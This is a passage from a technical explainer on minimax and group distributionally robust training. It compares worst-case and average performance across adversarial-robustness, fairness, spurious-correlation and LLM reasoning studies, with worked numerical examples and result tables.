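The first bracket is the increase in average loss, and the second is the decrease in worst-case loss. Their sum can't exceed the gap between the pooled model's worst and average losses. In the running example (L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 3(1 − θ)², with θ between 0.5 and 1), that gap is 0.5625 − 0.375 = 0.1875. Average loss rises by 0.027 and worst-case loss falls by 0.161. These changes add up to the whole gap because the two losses are equal at the minimax solution.

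Training the pooled model is therefore enough to bound how much minimax training can change the average and worst losses. If the pooled model's worst loss is 0.42 and its average loss is 0.40, minimax training can raise the average loss by at most 0.02 and lower the worst loss by at most 0.02.

The above applies to exact solutions, compared by their loss on the training data. A minimax model can beat the pooled model on average if training stops short of the optimum, or if the comparison uses new data or measures accuracy instead of loss. In the constrained run on corrupted digits, for example, test error fell on all four sets.

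The average can also be taken over individual examples or over whole datasets. Corrupted copies of one dataset all have the same size, so the mean over images equals the mean over datasets. Groups of people rarely have equal sizes, so the mean over people usually differs from the mean over groups. Ordinary training minimises the mean over people, so a worst-case model can easily have a better mean over groups without contradicting A ≤ A′.

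### When the distributions conflict

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, work out the best predictor for any dataset weights, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the class of models. Let p_i(x) be the probability of input x under distribution i, and p_i(y | x) the probability of answer y given that input. For cross-entropy and for squared error on the probabilities, the best prediction is

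h(x) = Σ_i w_i · p_i(x) · p_i(y | x) / Σ_i w_i · p_i(x)

The prediction h(x) is the true probability of y given x in the weighted mixture. Its cross-entropy loss on distribution i is the lowest loss achievable on that distribution plus the mean relative entropy between p_i(y | x) and h(x). That mean is zero only if the two agree wherever distribution i has data.

Suppose one input makes up 90% of the first distribution and 10% of the second, and the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. With equal weights on the two distributions, the model's predicted probability of "yes" is h = 0.84. On this input, the first distribution's loss is then 0.015 above its minimum and the second's is 0.724 above. Raising the second distribution's weight to 0.9 moves h to 0.6. After weighting by how often the input occurs in each distribution, this change lowers the second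 distribution's total loss by 0.054 and raises the first's by 0.190.

There is no trade-off between average and worst-case loss if p_i(y | x) is the same under every distribution, because h(x) then equals it for any weights. There is also none if each input reveals which distribution it came from, since only one term in each sum is then non-zero. In both cases, one model achieves the lowest possible loss on every distribution, so it minimises both the average and the maximum. Legible corrupted digits mostly meet these conditions, because a noisy 7 still has the label 7 and usually looks noisy.

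A conflict can still arise if the class of models is too small to contain that ideal predictor. This happens in the running example because the model must use the same θ for both distributions. If it could distinguish them, it could use θ = 0.5 for the first and θ = 1 for the second, the two ends of the allowed range, and the losses would be 0.25 and 0 instead of 0.402 for both. A larger network can remove this kind of conflict, so training one is an easy way to test for it.

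No network, however large, can be right on every distribution if the same input has different correct answers in different distributions. Suppose one dataset has upright digits, another has upside-down digits, and a rotated 9 looks exactly like a 6. A classifier that treats every image as upright gets all the upright 6s and 9s right and all the upside-down ones wrong. Any other rule at best moves errors from one dataset to the other. Since 6s and 9s make up 20% of the digits, the two error rates always add up to at least 20%.

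### A proof that small perturbations can conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proves that an attacker can create the same contradiction with small changes to the input. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

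Suppose d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95. Each weak feature has a mean of ±0.02, so it's almost useless by itself. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

The perturbation *Shift* moves every weak feature by 2η = 0.04 against the label, so that the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. A second perturbation, *Flip*, reverses the sign of the strong feature, a change of size 2, and leaves the other features unchanged.

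| Classifier | Accuracy after Shift | Accuracy after Flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Both rows add up to 100%, and the proof shows that this is true of every classifier. After Shift, an input with label +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. After Flip, an input with label −1 has exactly the same distribution. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and let q be that probability on inputs with the signs the other way round. The two accuracies are

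after Shift: ½ · p + ½ · (1 − q)

after Flip: ½ · q + ½ · (1 − p)

The two errors add up to one, so the mean error is exactly ½, no better than giving the same answer to every input. An attacker who can choose any perturbation of the same size causes at least as much error.

A second theorem replaces Flip with small rotations and translations, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If these can move the strong feature to N positions, the mean error over the two types of attack is at least ½ minus a term of order 1/√N. Shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49.

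According to the paper, these distributions are much simpler than real data. The shift also depends on the label, whereas a camera adds the same kind of noise to a 6 as to a 9. The theorem therefore shows that a severe conflict is possible under attack, but it gives little evidence about how often fixed corruptions cause one.

### Experiments with several types of attack

Three studies from 2019 trained one network against several types of attack and compared two objectives. The average objective trains on every attacked version of an image, and the maximum objective favours the version with the highest loss. Each type of attack limits the changes to an image's pixels differently. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to any single pixel, an ℓ₁ attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an ℓ₂ attack limits the square root of the sum of their squares.

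Each pair in the table below shows accuracy under attack, first with the average objective and then with the maximum. CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limits on the attacks differ between studies, so only numbers within a pair are comparable. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) tested all three types of attack, while Wang and colleagues used two types and two network designs.

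| Study and data | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, MNIST | 76.7 → 71.7 | 58.3 → 56.0 | 53.9 → 62.6 | 63.0 → 63.4 |
| The same, CIFAR10 | 64.1 → 65.7 | not tested | 60.8 → 62.5 | 62.5 → 64.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | 65.2 → 51.0 | 60.1 → 61.9 | 39.2 → 52.6 | 54.8 → 55.2 |
| The same, CIFAR10 | 42.5 → 44.9 | 65.0 → 61.7 | 54.0 → 39.4 | 53.8 → 48.7 |
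| Wang and colleagues, MNIST, fully connected network | 75.1 → 76.0 | 79.0 → 79.2 | not tested | 77.0 → 77.6 |
| The same, convolutional network | 89.0 → 89.2 | 85.6 → 86.0 | not tested | 87.3 → 87.6 |

The maximum objective raised both the lowest accuracy and the mean in five of the six comparisons, and lowered both in the sixth. None of the comparisons shows the expected trade-off, in which worst-case performance improves and average performance falls. On MNIST, however, accuracy against some types of attack did improve at the expense of accuracy against others.

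Most of the differences in mean accuracy are too small to interpret. The first two studies ran their attacks on 1,000 test images, where an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested more settings, with six strengths of the ℓ₂ attack for each of the two networks. The maximum objective had higher worst-type accuracy in all twelve settings, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Mean accuracy rose in ten and fell in two, by at most 0.35 points. This version of the objective includes their penalty on unequal weights, which keeps it closer to the average and should reduce any loss in mean accuracy.

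On CIFAR10, the networks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images under both objectives. No training errors remained to trade between attacks, so any difference in the networks' accuracy comes from how well they handle new images.

The sixth comparison needs another explanation, because a model that exactly minimises the maximum training loss can't have a higher maximum than one trained on the average. Maini and colleagues conclude that training with the maximum reached a poor local minimum. They replaced the separate attacks with a single attack that, at every step, tries a move of each type and keeps the move that raises the loss most. On CIFAR10 this gave accuracies of 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0% for the three types. The lowest is 5.5 points above the lowest for the average objective, and the mean also rose, from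 53.8% to 55.1%.

On MNIST, part of the problem was the attacks, which follow the gradient of the loss. The networks learned to ignore any pixel whose value stays below about 0.3. Most background pixels are zero, so the gradient there is also zero and doesn't indicate how to change them. The training loss is then low even though damaging changes exist. One network in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* classified 75.7% of images correctly under a gradient-based ℓ₂ attack, but only 59.7% under a gradient-free one. Maini and colleagues found that only 10% of their settings for the maximum objective gave more than 40% accuracy against all attacks together.

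Training on fixed corruptions avoids this failure because applying a corruption doesn't require searching for the worst change. These studies also take the maximum separately for each image, as adversarial training does, so they are only indirect evidence about minimising the largest of several average losses.

### The cost of covering every type with one model

In these experiments, accuracy depended less on whether a network was trained on the average or the maximum than on whether it had to resist every attack or only one. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* also trained a specialist network for each attack type. On CIFAR10, the specialists reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ₁ attacks, compared with 65.7% and 62.5% for the network trained on the maximum. On MNIST, the joint network was 16 to 19 points below the specialist for every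 attack type.

The specialists can't replace the model trained for the worst case, because each fails against attacks it wasn't trained on. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ specialist classified only 12.1% of images correctly under ℓ₁ attacks, and the ℓ₁ specialist classified none correctly under ℓ∞ attacks.

Worst-case training can also lower accuracy on clean images, which the mean over attacks doesn't include. On CIFAR10, an undefended network had 95.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 91.2% for the network trained on the maximum. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, clean accuracy on CIFAR10 was 84.6% with the average objective and 81.0% with the maximum. A designer who cares about clean images has to include them among the distributions.

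Training on a single attack is sometimes enough. When Wang and colleagues set the ℓ₂ limit to 0.5, 99.98% of the images that the ℓ₂ attack produced were also within the ℓ∞ limit. Training the fully connected network on ℓ∞ attacks alone gave a mean accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 86.7% for the maximum objective. In theory, including a redundant attack does no harm, but here the penalty on unequal weights may have kept some training on the weaker attack.

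### Minimax fairness for groups of people

Fairness research applies the same objective to groups of people and provides the clearest examples of a large drop in average performance. Martinez and colleagues look for the Pareto-optimal classifier with the smallest worst-group loss, so that no group has a higher loss than necessary. They compare it with ordinary training and with balanced training, which samples all groups equally often and so corresponds to the uniform-mixture baseline.

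One task was to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die, using clinical notes from the MIMIC-III hospital records. The eight groups were defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, and each contained between 0.4% and 57% of the patients. Another task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using census records from the Adult dataset. Its four groups were defined by ethnicity and gender. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

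| Task and training | Mean over people | Mean over groups | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care, ordinary | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| Intensive care, balanced | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| Intensive care, minimax | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Income, ordinary | 84.7 | 87.8 | 80.6 |
| Income, balanced | 84.7 | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| Income, minimax | 84.5 | 87.8 | 80.6 |

In intensive care, minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy by 53.6 points over ordinary training but made 133 more errors per 1,000 patients. Balanced sampling alone accounts for 47.8 of those points. Compared with balanced training, minimax training lowered accuracy averaged over patients by 3.2 points but raised accuracy averaged over groups by 0.8. Whether it lowered average accuracy therefore depends on the baseline and on which average the designer cares about.

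The loss is so large because the groups are defined partly by outcome. Patients with very similar notes may live or die, so a classifier would have to give opposite answers to nearly the same input to do well on both groups. Reweighting can then do little except change how readily the classifier predicts death. Suppose 10% of patients die, and certain notes are three times as common among those who die as among survivors. The probability of death given these notes is 25%, so an ordinary classifier predicts survival. Weighting the two outcomes equally raises the estimate to 75% and reverses the prediction. The classifier now correctly classifies the patients with these notes who die, but misclassifies all those who survive.

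Results on skin lesions were similar. HAM10000 contains over 10,000 images of seven types of lesion, and Martinez and colleagues used the diagnosis as the group. They measured the *Brier score*, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. Switching from balanced to minimax training improved the worst group's score from 0.64 to 0.56, but worsened the mean over groups from 0.42 to 0.46 and the best group's score from about 0.19 to 0.33. The model improved on the rarest or hardest diagnoses by getting worse at the easier ones.

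On the income data, the groups were combinations of ethnicity and gender only, and the three kinds of training gave almost the same result. Compared with either baseline, minimax training worsened either mean by at most 0.2 points and improved the worst group's result by at most 0.1 points.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, used the same income data but defined six groups by race and income. They made education levels equally common in the training data but not in the test data. Accuracy on the worst group was 8.2% with ordinary training and 56.1% with group DRO, and mean accuracy over the groups rose from 54.7% to 69.5%. Each result is an average over ten runs.

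Group DRO may have lowered accuracy over all people, even though its mean over the six groups was higher. About 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that predicts this for everyone is right for 76% of people, but its mean accuracy over the six groups is only 50%. Konti and colleagues don't report the mean over people. Their figures imply that ordinary training had an accuracy above 99% on its best group, while group DRO reached only about 82% on its best, so group DRO's accuracy over all people can't have been higher than about 82%. They say in their discussion that gains for the worst group typically lower mean accuracy, which is probably true of the mean over people.

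The paper's own method also allows for changes within each group by training on altered examples that raise the loss, with a penalty for altering them too much. The worst group's accuracy rose further, to 61.3%, and the mean over groups rose to 71.5%. This is evidence that part of group DRO's error came from the shift between training and test data, and that reducing this part improved both measures.

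### Raising the best group's loss without helping the worst

Some of the cost that people associate with fairness comes from requiring equal error rates, which the minimax objective doesn't do. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) explains why no group does worse under the minimax solution than under equal error rates, and some may do better. If every group has the same error rate g, then g is also the worst-group error, so it can't be lower than the minimax value. In the minimax solution, every group's error is at most that value.

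One example is predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families are disadvantaged, so making predictions worse for one group without improving them for another only lowers the overall benefit.

Martinez and colleagues measured this loss for intensive-care patients. They adjusted the trained minimax classifier to bring the groups' accuracies closer together. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4% over patients and from 78.3% to 72.3% over groups. The worst group didn't benefit; its accuracy was 72.6% before the adjustment and 72.0% after. The adjustment also required knowing each patient's group, which the minimax classifier doesn't need.

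The choice of error measure can harm average performance even more. Diana and colleagues point out that a classifier that always predicts the negative class has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it is an exact minimax solution for that measure but useless for anything else. They therefore minimise the overall error while keeping each group's false positive rate below a limit. They recommend a similar limit for ordinary error rates, because raising the limit slightly may greatly lower the overall error. The same reasoning applies to the intermediate objectives in the previous section.

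Each limit has a multiplier that adds to the group's weight, as with the bounds in that section, but here the basic weight is the group's share of the population. The classifier therefore differs from an ordinarily trained one only where a limit requires it.

### Training language models to reason

For language models, the groups can be sets of problems that differ in difficulty. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,100 problems. Their baseline was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which treats every problem alike. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem (four in this study) and compares each answer's reward with their mean reward to score it.

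The method sorts problems into groups by how often the model recently solved them in eight attempts. Problems change groups as the model improves, unlike in ordinary group DRO, where the groups are fixed. A multiplicative-weights update then gives more weight to groups with a high recent loss. This loss is averaged over the problems in each group, so a large group of easy problems doesn't gain weight because of its size.

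A problem counted as solved if at least one of the model's eight answers was correct. Compared with GRPO, reweighting raised the share of solved problems in mathematical benchmarks by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% for the three model sizes. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would take a model from solving 50% of the problems to solving 55%.

An improvement in the average makes sense here, because easy and hard problems don't require different answers to the same question, and reweighting mainly changes where training effort goes. If all four answers to a problem are right, or all four are wrong, they have the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in 81% of cases for a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, but in only 12.5% of cases for one that it solves half the time. Putting less effort into solved problems can therefore help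 the average as well as the hard groups.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the worst-case objective. Panaganti and colleagues also tested a method that, instead of reweighting, changes how many answers the model samples for each group while keeping the mean number fixed. Its average gain was 10.1%, almost the same as the 10.6% from reweighting. Distributing training effort better across groups may explain most of the improvement.

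The loss that sets the weights is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GRPO's scores for the answers to one problem add up to zero, so before the model updates on a new set of answers, the mean loss on a problem is only the penalty for drifting from the original model. The group with the highest loss may therefore not have the lowest success rate. The benchmark averages also don't show how well the model did on the hardest group.

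### Conditions for a large or small cost

Worst-case training lowered average performance a lot when similar inputs had opposite correct answers in different groups and the average was taken over people. Both conditions held in intensive care, where group membership depended on the outcome and most patients belonged to groups for which performance got worse. Uneven group sizes make the drop larger because a small group's gain adds little to that average.

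Average performance fell only slightly when the groups shared nearly the same relation between input and answer, as they did on the income data with groups based on ethnicity and gender, but in such cases there may also be little to gain from worst-case training. The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues fall between these extremes, with group DRO lowering average accuracy by one to three points.

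Average performance did not measurably fall, and sometimes improved, when the worst-case objective directed training towards examples that the model could still learn from. This explains the results on reasoning problems and is a plausible reason for most of those on attacked images. The effect depends on training lowering the maximum loss. In the CIFAR10 comparison where training did not lower it, both average and worst-case performance were worse.

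Minimax training on known corruptions should usually sacrifice relatively little average performance, because the corruptions leave the correct answers unchanged and the datasets have equal sizes. The main exceptions are small networks and corruptions that make different digits look alike. To tell which applies, a designer can train a larger network on the same pooled data. If the gap between its worst and average training loss shrinks, limited capacity was at least part of the cause. If the gap persists and models trained on single corruptions do much better than the joint model, the corruptions probably require conflicting answers. If those models do no better, the loss on the worst corruption cannot be reduced much, and minimax training on the raw loss could worsen performance on the other corruptions for almost no gain.

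## Carrying the worst-case gain over to new data

A larger network can resolve much of the conflict between datasets, but it may also fit every training example. If it does, minimax training can't reduce the largest training loss any further, because a model with zero loss on every dataset minimises both the average and the maximum. Such a model can still make many errors on new data from one of the distributions.

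Suppose a network has training losses of 0.001 on clean digits and 0.002 on noisy ones, but losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on new images. No other model can lower the worst training loss by more than 0.002. The dataset weights also hardly move. With a step size of 0.1, a difference of 0.001 between the losses changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of e^0.0001 per step, so doubling the ratio takes about 6,900 steps. Calculating the weights from the losses on new images would move them faster, but it would improve the model little because the gradients would still come from training images it already fits.

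The *generalisation gap* is the loss on new data minus the training loss. Here it is 0.898 for the noisy digits. Minimax training acts only on the training losses, so it lowers the worst-case loss on new data only if the gaps stay small.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues studied this failure on three tasks. In each, an irrelevant feature of the input predicts the label for most training examples (a *spurious correlation*). Each combination of label and feature forms a group.

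- Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA is the task of telling blond from dark hair. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

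They used a pretrained ResNet50 network for the images and the pretrained language model BERT for the sentences. With standard settings, models trained on either objective reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. They then tried two ways of strengthening *regularisation*, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. One was a larger penalty of λ · ‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters, with λ raised from 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was *early stopping*, with one pass through the images instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and three passes through MultiNLI instead of 20.

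The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

| Data and regularisation | Average | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 → 97.4 | 60.0 → 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 → 96.6 | 21.3 → 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 → 93.2 | 6.7 → 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 → 94.7 | 41.1 → 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 → 93.5 | 37.8 → 86.7 |
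| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 → 91.8 | 25.0 → 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 → 82.0 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 → 81.4 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

On CelebA with standard settings, the choice of objective made no difference to accuracy on the worst group. With early stopping, group DRO's accuracy was 63 points higher on that group and 2.8 points lower on average.

Regularisation didn't help the worst group under ordinary training, and on the image tasks it lowered that group's accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ordinarily trained network classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly. It could no longer fit all the training images, so it fitted the larger groups at the expense of a small one. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group in training, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

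The 63-point difference on CelebA exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because ordinary training had only one pass over the data and nobody had tuned it for the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping time for both objectives, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with ordinary training and 88.9% with group DRO.

The right kind of regularisation also depends on the model. On MultiNLI, none of the seven penalties tried, from 0.01 to 10, gave BERT noticeably better worst-group accuracy than no penalty, and only early stopping helped.

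The groups used in training don't have to be exactly right. In another CelebA experiment with the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups.

### An adjustment for small groups

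Even with strong regularisation, small groups have larger gaps. On Waterbirds, the difference between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

min over θ of max over g of [training loss of group g + C/√n_g]

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and C is a constant tuned on validation data, which is held-out data for choosing settings. With C = 2, the addition is 0.267 for a group of 56 examples and 0.034 for one of 3,498. Training therefore keeps working on the small group until its loss is about 0.23 below the large group's.

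With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points and average accuracy hardly changed. Setting C to 4 on Waterbirds overcompensated, and the model did worse on the larger groups.

Corrupted copies of one dataset all have the same n_g, so the adjustment adds the same constant to every loss and has no effect. The copies' gaps can still differ, for instance if the network memorises faint noise more easily than it learns to ignore it. In that case, a designer could add each corruption's measured gap to its loss, updating the gap during training because it grows as the network fits the data.

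### Why the weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that reweighting can produce exactly the same model as ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each example's gradient is then a multiple of its input, so every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights.

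Suppose a linear model has three parameters that start at zero and two training examples. The input x₁ = (1, 0, 1) has the answer 1, and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) has the answer 0. After any number of steps, the parameters have the form a · x₁ + b · x₂. Fitting both examples requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, which gives a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. If training converges to zero loss, the final parameters must therefore be (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Weighting the examples 90 to 10 instead of equally changes the path and speed of training but not these final parameters. The parameters (1, 0, 0) also fit both examples and give different predictions on new inputs, but training from zero cannot reach them under any weighting.

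The result holds for weights that change during training, as in group DRO, if they settle at positive values. It extends to very wide neural networks with squared loss. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but regardless of the weights, their direction converges to that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, which leaves the most room between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

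A small penalty on the parameters makes little difference. If the training loss of a very wide network still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model trained on six digits, five 0s and one 1. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters, both without a penalty and with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, they ended at different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

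These theorems assume linear or extremely wide models and training without early stopping. Sagawa and colleagues found an exception on Waterbirds with standard settings, where group DRO raised test accuracy on the worst group by 17 points even though both networks classified every training image correctly. So in a network of ordinary size, the weights can still influence which of the many perfectly fitting models training finds, but the CelebA result shows that this effect is unreliable.

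Zhai and colleagues discuss changing the loss, which other researchers had shown to work for linear classifiers. For a large margin z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight of 8 is equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 8 ≈ 2.1, a reduction that becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss instead falls as 1/z³, a weight of 8 is equivalent to halving the margin, so the weights keep their effect however large the margin is.

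### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

Two simpler methods do nearly as well as group DRO on these benchmarks. One samples every group equally often, and the other discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tried 50 settings for each method, ran each setting five times and selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

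In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way and then replace only its last layer. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's internal features, fitted to a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. They average ten such fits, each on a different balanced subset.

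The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with tuned settings.

| Study and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| The same, equal sampling | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| The same, group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues, ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| The same, equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
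| The same, discarding examples | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| The same, group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| The same, new last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

Results for ordinary training on CelebA range from 46.9% to 79.7%, which is a wider gap than most differences between methods within a study. Idrissi and colleagues searched more learning rates and batch sizes, and their best setting included a strong penalty. A fair test of minimax training has to tune the baseline with the same hyperparameter search as the minimax method.

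On a fourth dataset, online comments labelled as toxic or not, discarding examples gave 71.8% and group DRO 69.9%. Over all four datasets, group DRO averaged 80.5% and discarding examples 78.8%. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, and without that dataset discarding examples is ahead by about 0.9 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because the suspicious words occur in only about 7% of the pairs. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest keeps 9,126 pairs, or 4% of the data. Group DRO can counter a mild shortcut without discarding so much data.

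Discarding examples also loses less worst-group accuracy under weak regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for discarding, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. The maximum-margin classifier offers a possible explanation, since it is determined only by the examples nearest the boundary. Removing data can change which examples those are, whereas reweighting can't. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing lowers the worst-group error of a support vector machine when the data have heavy tails.

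The success of the new last layer suggests that the network had already learned the right features in ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The accuracy of a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background had too much influence on their classifications.

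The new layer needs held-out data, because fitting it on the original training set works much less well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Unlike in these benchmarks, the datasets with known corruptions already have equal sizes, so equal sampling is the same as the uniform-mixture baseline. Discarding examples to balance them would achieve nothing. The corruption is also unrelated to the label, so a new last layer has no shortcut to remove. If noise damages the features, the earlier layers have to change. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, fit this explanation. An ordinary ResNet50 was 39.8% accurate. Fitting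 a new last layer to a mix of normal photographs and versions with altered textures gave 40.7%, while training the whole network on the same mix gave 45.7%.

### A comparison across twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. In the main comparison, the methods had no group labels, so group DRO treated each class as a group. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for training a new last layer.

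Most of group DRO's advantage comes from one dataset. On CheXpert's chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. Over the other eleven datasets, the mean gain was 2.0 points, and group DRO did worse than ordinary training on five of them.

The benefit depended on how the training data differed from the test data. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on datasets where some classes were rare. The case closest to a rare corruption is one where some attributes were rare but unrelated to the label. In that case, balancing the data for the last layer made no difference, and balancing it for the earlier layers gained 1.1 points. When attributes in the test data were missing from the training data, both kinds of balancing lowered accuracy slightly.

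Two more recent methods from the previous section address generalisation more directly. Konti and colleagues (2025) alter training examples to prepare the model for shifts within each group. Panaganti and colleagues (2026) let the groups change, so that the weights can still have an effect as long as unsolved problems remain. Neither study tests corrupted images, and neither replaces a broad comparison like that of Yang and colleagues.

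### How many examples several distributions require

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its examples, and collecting more examples narrows the gap directly. For a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, estimating every classifier's error to within ε takes about d/ε² examples for one distribution and dk/ε² for k distributions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, notes that dk/ε² examples are also necessary if the estimates have to hold for every classifier on every distribution.

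Finding one good model takes fewer. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the minimax value, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the two formulas give:

| Distributions | Separate problems, dk/ε² | Joint problem, (d + k)/ε² |
| --- | --- | --- |
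| 4 | 1.6 million | 401,600 |
| 40 | 16 million | 416,000 |
| 400 | 160 million | 560,000 |

The lower number requires sampling that adapts to the current losses. The algorithm uses multiplicative weights and keeps a dataset for each distribution. Whenever distribution i reaches a new highest weight, the algorithm adds examples until that dataset has about w_i · (d + k)/ε² of them. It reuses stored examples, so the total depends only on the highest weight each distribution reaches. If four distributions reach highest weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, which sum to 1.35, the total is about 1.35 · (d + k)/ε². A plan that fixes the sizes in advance has to give each distribution enough examples for the case where that distribution is the hardest.

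The proof's logarithmic factors are large. It bounds the sum of the highest weights by a constant times the eighth power of ln(k/(εδ)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 40 distributions and ε = δ = 0.05, this power is about 77 million, although the sum can't exceed 40 because no weight exceeds one. The theorem shows how the requirement grows but doesn't establish the savings in the table for realistic numbers of distributions.

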